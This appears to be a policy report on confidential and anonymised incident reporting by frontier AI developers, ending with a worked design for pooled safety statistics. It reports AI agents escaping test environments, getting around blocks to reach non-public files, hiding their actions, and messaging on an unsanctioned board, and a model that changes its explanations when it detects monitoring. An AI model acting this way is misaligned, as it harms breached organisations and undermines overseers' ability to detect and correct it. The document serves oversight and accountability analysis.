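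There is no evidence that any company left, but the terms would have hidden a departure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions xAI among the developers that have given METR access to models. xAI was not one of the four participants, and outsiders can't tell whether it left, declined to join or was never invited.

Unlike INPO, METR has no insurer supporting it and no power to fine or expel anyone, so a developer could withdraw with almost no consequences. The option to withdraw silently may have been necessary to get four competitors to join an untried process. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

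### Comparisons and unflattering claims

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for them to take part, because none had to fear coming last in a published ranking. It also removed the pressure such a ranking would have put on the weakest. METR describes nothing like INPO's private meeting of chief executives. A developer with poor monitoring would learn of METR's concerns from the private report it received, but its rivals would have no basis for pressing it to improve.

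METR says its need for good relations with the companies made it reluctant to object to redactions unless they were fairly serious, and also led it to leave out some unflattering claims. It omitted these claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor might have cut them from any report, but readers can't judge them for themselves. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these considerations.

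In a comment below the published summary, one reader objected that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. METR depends on the companies mainly for access to unreleased models and internal records, which it cannot get elsewhere. A developer that disliked its treatment could refuse to take part again. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

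### Reasons to be candid with METR

Under the condition for honest reporting described earlier, each company's private report gave it more reason to be truthful than a published average would have. METR's own tests could have exposed a false claim about a model. They were less likely to expose an unreported incident, and companies faced no formal penalty for concealing one.

The companies also had to trust METR to keep their information confidential. METR (2026) says it tests and audits its security at least once a year and regularly reviews who has access. In August it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The legal protection is weaker than in the offshore scheme SafeOCS, because no special confidentiality law covers data that a company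 gives to a private non-profit.

Companies told METR about incidents they had not published, but these reports do not show how much the companies held back, or whether they would have disclosed the incidents to a body that published everything under their names.

### A critical review under Anthropic's name

METR was less restrained in a review it published on 8 May, eleven days before the pilot report appeared. The review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised the sample size of a survey of Anthropic's staff and the framing of its questions, and said the results were little evidence about the overall risk.

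METR was willing to criticise a company by name when reviewing that company's published claims. The pilot had a different purpose and had to keep four competitors involved.

The Anthropic argument examined in the May review relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

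### The October approach to redactions

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cited that approach as the source of the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report did not mention those removals individually. It opened with a general statement that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to the conclusions. The October approach therefore improved an existing practice. Because the assessment of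 Anthropic had begun in August, the approach probably put in writing terms that METR was already using.

The notices show readers that evidence is missing, but the company still chooses what to redact and METR decides which redactions are important. A notice always identifies who made the redactions when the report covers one company, but it might not in a pooled report.

In October METR also proposed a set of questions that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. Its guidance to developers covers three subjects:

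- what a company's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour;
- whether the company's agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

If several developers answered the same questions, outsiders could begin to compare them, which METR had tried to avoid encouraging in the pilot.

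### The November assessment of Anthropic

The assessment published on 5 November addressed the third subject. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. According to METR's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material included scores for unreleased models, training figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

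METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence included a public result from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

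Other claims are much harder for readers to check. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

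Even this named report left some models anonymous. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models appeared as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic gave METR and that differed from its internal ones. As with IOGP's coded company results, readers could compare the entries without learning exactly what they were.

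| | Four-company pilot | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About four weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Subject | Risks from agents used inside the companies | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| Overall conclusion about | The group | Anthropic |
| Company's control over its information | Could redact it or have it published without its name | Could redact anything non-public |
| Important evidence missing from the public report | None, except where noted | Most of the most informative evidence |

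Redactions removed far more of the named report's evidence. Companies may redact more when they are named, but the difference in subject could also explain the gap. Details of how a company speeds up its research are worth more to competitors than most information about how it monitors its agents, so Anthropic might have removed them from an unnamed report too.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

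Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

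The safety part of this argument is unusual among industries that report without names. An AI developer that explains why its research has accelerated might help other developers accelerate too, whereas an airline that explains a near miss does not help its rivals cause one. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the month the report appeared, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

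McCandlish's reason also applies mainly to competitors, and to the public because competitors would learn the details from any public release. It is a much weaker reason to keep the full report from a government body that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report.

### What the public August report left out

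In August Anthropic published another risk report and gave METR a private version. Both concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's research progress. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal work by the time it reaches that threshold.

The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading measures implied a speed-up of 1.97, 1.5% short of the threshold.

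The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but readers could not tell how close to the threshold the company thought it was. According to KSL, METR said that the public report overall understated the acceleration then under way. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold.

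This is rare direct evidence that a company can be more candid in confidence than in public, but it is only one case and does not show that Anthropic chose its wording to stay under the threshold. The public learned of the gap because METR could read both versions and discuss the difference under the company's name. In a pooled report on four companies, METR could hardly have said that one company's public claim was too low without identifying the company.

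McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its thresholds.

### No second industry-wide report by late November

The pilot report said METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. On 20 November, METR's page of risk assessments listed only two exercises: the four-company pilot and one that ran from August to October, which matches the dates of the work at Anthropic. Three days later, METR's list of updates did not include a second industry-wide report either.

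METR may already have started the next exercise in private. The pilot report appeared about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, so an exercise that began in November might not become public until 2027. No permanent industry body requires METR to keep to a timetable. If METR again lets companies withdraw without disclosing it, the public may not learn which companies began the exercise.

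## AI developers: threat sharing, incident reports and anonymised summaries

METR ran its own tests on the four companies' models but relied on the companies to tell it about incidents. Other arrangements for AI developers also rely on what the companies report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares warnings confidentially among its members. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, which will publish a summary without names. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations. The public learned of this from a victim, journalists, a prime minister and the companies' own announcements, not through either arrangement.

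### Warnings shared among six companies

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
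- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons.

A Frontier Model Forum member that finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models can send it to them so they can test and block it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. Members get specific warnings they can act on, which are more useful to them than an industry average. But members never have to share anything, and the Forum's public documents do not explain what stops a company from reading the others' warnings and sending none.

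The public learns very little about this sharing. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information and used it to improve their safeguards, but did not say how many warnings they had exchanged or how many members had contributed. The May brief and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* also contain no sector-wide safety figures. Publishing a quarterly count of jailbreaks would hardly help an attacker, though publishing a working jailbreak would be dangerous.

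The Forum would need more staff to become a data custodian. Its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, compared with INPO's budget of about $110 million. The Forum admits only companies with a track record of safety, which guards against adverse selection but may leave out the developers with the weakest practices. It plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

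### What California makes developers report

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
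- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

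The first three categories require actual harm. Amendments narrowed some of them in this way, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This mattered in the law's first year, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody died or was injured, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest to covering the incident because an agent tried to hide what it had done, but the incident would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

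The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The earlier hypothetical firm has $10 million at stake. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of catching it concealing an incident, its expected penalty is at most $100,000. If the firm gets nothing useful back for reporting, then reporting is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to the $10 million loss is below 1%.

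### An annual summary that could truthfully say zero

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a state portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. But state officials know which company each report concerns and may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The reporting section of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

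From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters, a Californian news outlet, pointed out that the public will not learn which models pose a threat. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the missing names, because the first report could truthfully list no such incidents for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack, unless some other event met the definition.

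Anonymity is also least useful for the incidents the law covers, because journalists would probably identify the developer in any AI incident that killed people. A near miss inside a company is much easier to keep anonymous, but developers don't have to report it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) says California needs to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

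Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also submit summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are also confidential, and the law does not require the annual incident report to cover them.

### How the UK institute and the OECD treat names

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself. Its first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models and gave most results without naming the model. Readers could see how quickly capabilities were growing but not which companies had the weakest safeguards. The institute does name models in other publications, such as the tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it and its American counterpart published in late 2024.

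The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct on AI. Companies answer its questions under their own names. The OECD's analysis of the answers lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the respondents and finds that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. But the companies describe how they manage risk rather than how often something goes wrong, so a company could describe excellent monitoring and still lose control of its agents. The answers resemble a public version of the chemical industry's early self-ratings.

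| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | What triggers it | Who sees it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | A member's decision to share | Members | That sharing takes place |
| SB 53 incident reports | Developers and members of the public | Four defined kinds of incident | State officials and bodies they choose to inform | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
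| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own testers | Access to a model | The institute | Trends mostly without names, and some named tests |
| OECD framework | Companies that choose to answer | A standard set of questions | Everyone | Named descriptions of practices |

### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

Before SB 53 took effect, only three of 13 AI companies studied by a Stanford group regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. No rule required disclosure of the 2026 intrusions.

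Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after the announcement, according to its technical report of August 2026.

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after outsiders had reported it.

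Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says Meta also found that its systems had entered places they should not have. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI each reported incidents months after they happened.

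In the table, a dash marks a date or reason that these accounts do not give.

| Company and event | Happened | Company knew | Told those affected | Public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July | The victim's announcement |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI's review after Hugging Face, then the prime minister's announcement |
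| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Before the press report | — | Early September | A Reuters investigation |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | — | By 25 September | OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | — |
| Meta, outside systems | — | — | — | Months later | — |
| Google | No intrusion in these accounts | — | — | — | — |

Google's row could mean that its agents did not enter outside systems, or that Google did not find or disclose a case. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which suggests, but does not prove, that the first disclosure led others to look for similar cases.

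A company can disclose an incident quickly. OpenAI did so within about five days when an agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached a chatbot on the internet. By then OpenAI had been under intense scrutiny for two months, so the speed may reflect outside pressure more than its usual practice.

### The Medicare portal: 84 days

The best-documented delay concerns a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

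Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The email came 84 days after the breach, which divides as follows:

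55 days until OpenAI recorded it + 29 days until OpenAI told the agency = 84 days

The first part of the delay came from a failure to notice, which no promise of confidentiality would have fixed, and the second part came from a decision. If OpenAI had followed a rule like SB 53's, which allows 15 days from discovery, it would have sent the notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The prime minister told the public in late September, in New York. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first.

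OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Six days after that email, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and six reports of past cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach was not among them. The framework may explain the omission. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. It sets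 no fixed timetable for complex cases, which include those that may require telling a third party. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into this category.

### Twenty-seven public incidents and more than 80

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, at most about a third of the total.

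The court has not tested these claims. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, because losing control of an agent is not the same as breaking into someone's system. Some of the unpublished cases may have been minor or still under investigation. OpenAI had warned that its six September reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurred. Readers could link the few published cases to a named company but had no total, while people living near chemical companies in Europe get only an anonymous total.

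As with Anthropic's private risk report, a company told an outside body more than it told the public. But the attorney general had legal powers that METR lacks, so the case supports compelling companies to disclose at least as much as it supports keeping their disclosures confidential. He also put the number in a public complaint, so another developer might conclude that what it tells an investigator privately will become public.

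### What these cases can and cannot show

The table lists only intrusions that somebody eventually made public, so it cannot show how many companies have not disclosed theirs. Most of the entries are OpenAI's, partly because Hugging Face, journalists and a state investigation exposed its incidents, and partly because it then searched its own records and published some of what it found, so a company that searches less will look better. The table also doesn't show how many agents each company ran, so readers cannot compare failure rates.

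The cases show that developers cannot be relied on to disclose serious intrusions on their own. OpenAI knew of the wiki takeover and kept it from the public, and it knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency. The cases do not show that a confidential channel would have worked better, because there is no comparable group of developers whose reports are legally protected.

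### The case for protecting AI incident reports

Aviation's staff reporting programmes protect people from punishment when they report honest mistakes. AI developers could argue for similar protection, because outsiders often cannot detect an incident that the developer does not look for, and a developer has a reason to search less if each discovery brings a lawsuit. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age.

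California's complaint gives this argument some force, since it draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The civil penalties themselves could be small, however. California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be

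80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is less than one day of OpenAI's search. A court could count the violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

The Frontier Model Forum's May brief makes the related argument that companies will share fewer warnings about near misses if sharing one with other companies means they must also report it to a regulator. The Forum would require reports only for clearly defined, serious incidents and leave early warnings to voluntary channels. It adds that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with reports of little value.

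### Objections to aviation-style protection

The aviation programmes mainly protect individual employees, and only for inadvertent errors. For an AI developer, running powerful agents with weak monitoring is a management choice. According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Lawmakers could protect an engineer who reports such a gap without protecting the company that left it open. SB 53 already protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

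Secrecy can also hurt the organisation whose system the agent entered. Services Australia could not repair its portal until someone told it about the flaw, and an industry-wide count of incidents would not have identified that flaw. Any protection for reports would have to preserve the duty to warn victims.

Investigators can check pilots' reports against radar tracks, but the equivalent for AI agents is mostly the developer's own logs. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but a less capable victim might notice nothing. If a regulator cannot inspect the logs, protecting developers that report incidents makes it safer for them to be honest, but does not make them more likely to be caught if they conceal something.

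OpenAI said it stayed silent because it wanted more facts about the Medicare breach and did not regard the wiki takeover as a security incident. It did not mention fear of punishment, but companies rarely admit to fearing lawsuits, so its explanations don't rule that out. A clear definition of a reportable incident and a deadline for reporting would address both of the reasons it gave.

OpenAI has since moved towards supporting compulsory rules. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has also asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging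 Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but it might miss the agents' takeover of the German wiki because they may not have obtained anything confidential.

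## A pooled safety report for AI developers: a worked design

Neither METR nor the Frontier Model Forum publishes a regular safety figure for AI developers as a group. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might do so, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. With so few likely members, it would struggle to publish a total that hides each company's figure.

### A plan without reporting rules

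OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

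*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan also cites reports that the body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying outside auditors. None of these accounts mentions an indicator, a data custodian or a policy on naming companies, and none says that the body has opened. Its enforcement powers are undecided.

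The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine and expel members. Firms send it statistics on customer complaints every quarter, and it publishes disciplinary records that name firms and brokers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind. Without the government, the companies could copy FINRA's structure but would have no law requiring firms to join, and they would have to decide whether to name companies, as FINRA does.

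Membership may also be small. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If neither company joins, the first report might cover only the three founders.

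### What the report could count

The indicators below are illustrations, not proposals from the companies. The first and third are lagging indicators, and the second is a leading one.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised agent actions per million agent-hours | Confirmed actions outside an agent's written permissions | Hours that all agents ran, in millions |
| Share of agent activity monitored | Agent-hours that a working monitor examined | All agent-hours, including internal research and training |
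| Days from discovery to disclosure | Total days between the company's first record of each incident and its notice to those affected | Number of incidents |

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so ten agents that run side by side for an hour add ten.

### One incident or 70,000 messages

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to count unauthorised actions. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment, and agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI could have recorded one incident, 1,200 escapes or 70,000 messages. If its agents had run for 2 million hours that quarter, the rate per million agent-hours would have been 0.5, 600 or 35,000. An incident count leaves out the scale of each incident, but if every message counts, one event can outweigh several years of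 other data. A custodian could count incidents and separately publish the number of agents involved.

A company can also lower its count by giving its agents broader permissions. If it lets them use any website they can reach, fewer of their actions are unauthorised, even though the agents behave as before. Counting bad behaviour that developers deliberately provoke in simulations would punish them for testing. But the Hugging Face attack also began in a test, so the rule should exclude an action only if it stayed inside the simulation.

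Even honestly reported rates may not be comparable after a change of model. Suppose agents complete a million one-hour tasks a year and take 20 unauthorised actions, a rate of 20 per million agent-hours. A new model completes the same number of tasks in 15 minutes each and also takes 20 unauthorised actions. The agents now run for 250,000 hours, so the rate rises to 80 per million, although each task is as safe as before. Reporting the rate per task would fix this, but tasks may not be comparable either, because a more capable model may take on tasks that last for days.

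A new model may also hide more of its bad behaviour than its predecessor did. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in only 3.4%. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and to change its explanations. The fall of about four-fifths may be real, but a custodian that relied on monitors to count bad behaviour could not easily tell whether the model was behaving better or hiding more.

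### Monitoring coverage

The share of activity monitored has a simpler formula, but companies could define "monitored" differently. One company might have a second AI model read every action and the reasoning behind it, while another might store the logs and search them for a few suspicious words. Both could report 100%. To make the figures comparable, the custodian could plant known violations in each company's logs and publish the share that the company's monitors caught.

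Companies can also leave activity out of the denominator. Training runs and experimental agents are easy to forget, and OpenAI found some of its own incidents only when it searched old training and test runs. Pooling also hides differences between companies. If one firm monitors 99% of 90 million agent-hours and another monitors 40% of 10 million, the pooled figure is about 93%.

Pooled share = (89.1 + 4) / 100 = 93.1%

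The published figure looks reassuring, but the smaller firm accounts for 6 million of the 6.9 million unmonitored hours.

### Days to disclosure

An average delay leaves out incidents that a company never discloses. Suppose a company has ten incidents and discloses nine of them to the people affected, each after five days. If it never discloses the tenth, its average is five days. If it discloses the tenth after 95 days, its average rises to 14 days, so it looks worse for having been more honest.

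A better figure to publish would be the share of incidents disclosed within 15 days of discovery, with every undisclosed incident counted as late. The company would then score 90% in both cases. The figure would still depend on the company telling the custodian that the tenth incident existed, and the company could delay the official "discovery" by leaving an alert unread. The 15 days should therefore run from the first alert or staff note, whose date an auditor can find in the logs. Counting from that date, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach.

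### How a total of 97 gives away the largest firm

Suppose the custodian has solved these problems, and five developers report 60, 25, 5, 4 and 3 incidents for the year. The custodian publishes only the total, 97.

The firm with 25 incidents subtracts its own figure from the total and learns that the other four had 72 between them. If it guesses that the largest firm had all 72, the guess is only 12 too high, or 20%. If it also assumes that the three small firms had about three each, its guess falls to 63, which is 5% too high. Publishing an average instead of a total does not prevent this, because anyone can multiply 19.4 by five.

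Statistical agencies face the same problem when one or two companies dominate an industry. Many use the p-percent rule, which treats a total as unsafe to publish if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent:

Total − largest − second-largest < p% × largest

The left side is the amount the other firms reported, which is also the size of the second firm's error. Here it is 97 − 60 − 25 = 12. The total fails if p is 25%, because the error must then be at least 15, but passes if p is 10%, because the error then needs to be only 6. Agencies usually keep their value of p secret, because knowing it would help a company refine its guess.

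Combining two years of data wouldn't help if the same firm dominated both, since doubling every count leaves the error at 20%. With fewer members, the guess becomes more accurate. If the three founders had reported 60, 25 and 5, the total would be 90 and the second firm's guess at the largest figure would be 65, about 8% too high. The total would then fail even at 10%.

A pooled rate protects firms better if the custodian keeps the total number of agent-hours secret. Suppose the five firms' agents ran for 20 million hours, with 4.85 incidents per million hours. Without the total hours, the second firm cannot work out the total number of incidents from the rate, so it cannot subtract its own 25. But readers then cannot tell whether a falling rate means fewer incidents or more hours, as with the fatal accident rate in oil and gas.

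### A resignation reveals the exact figure

After the first report, the firm with 25 incidents leaves the scheme. To show a fair trend, the custodian recalculates last year's total for the four remaining members and publishes 72. Anyone can now subtract 72 from the original total of 97 and get the departed firm's exact figure. In a sector of several hundred companies, several would usually join or leave between reports, which would hide each one's figure, but among five developers a single departure may be the only change.

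The custodian could avoid this by not recalculating, but the published total would then fall by 26% even if nothing else changed. Readers who knew of the departure could still estimate the firm's figure from the difference. If the custodian also kept the departure secret, as METR's pilot terms allowed, the fall would look like progress.

Members could instead agree in advance to have their last figure published if they leave. Weak performers would then gain less by leaving, although some companies might refuse to join on those terms.

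### Adding numbers that nobody can read

A company may also worry that the custodian will leak its figure or have to hand it to a court. Secure multiparty computation removes this risk by letting several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the figures that go into it.

In the simplest version, each firm splits its figure into three numbers and sends one to each of three servers run by separate organisations. The first two numbers are random, between 000 and 999. The firm chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its true figure. The table shows this for the three largest firms in the example.

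| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 | 060 |
| Firm with 25 | 530 | 118 | 377 | 025 |
| Firm with 5 | 291 | 640 | 074 | 005 |
| Server's total, last three digits | 233 | 631 | 226 | 090 |

Server A receives only 412, 530 and 291, which look equally random whatever the firms reported. Each server adds the numbers it received and publishes the last three digits of the sum. Those results add up to 1,090, and the last three digits give the firms' total, 90. Two servers cannot work out a firm's figure by combining the numbers it sent them, because that requires the numbers from all three.

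The Boston Women's Workforce Council used secure computation, with software from Boston University, to measure the area's gender pay gap. For the council's 2016 report, almost 70 employers entered pay data covering more than 100,000 workers. Software in each employer's web browser disguised the figures before they were sent. The council learned that women earned about 77 cents for every dollar men earned, but nobody outside an employer saw that employer's payroll.

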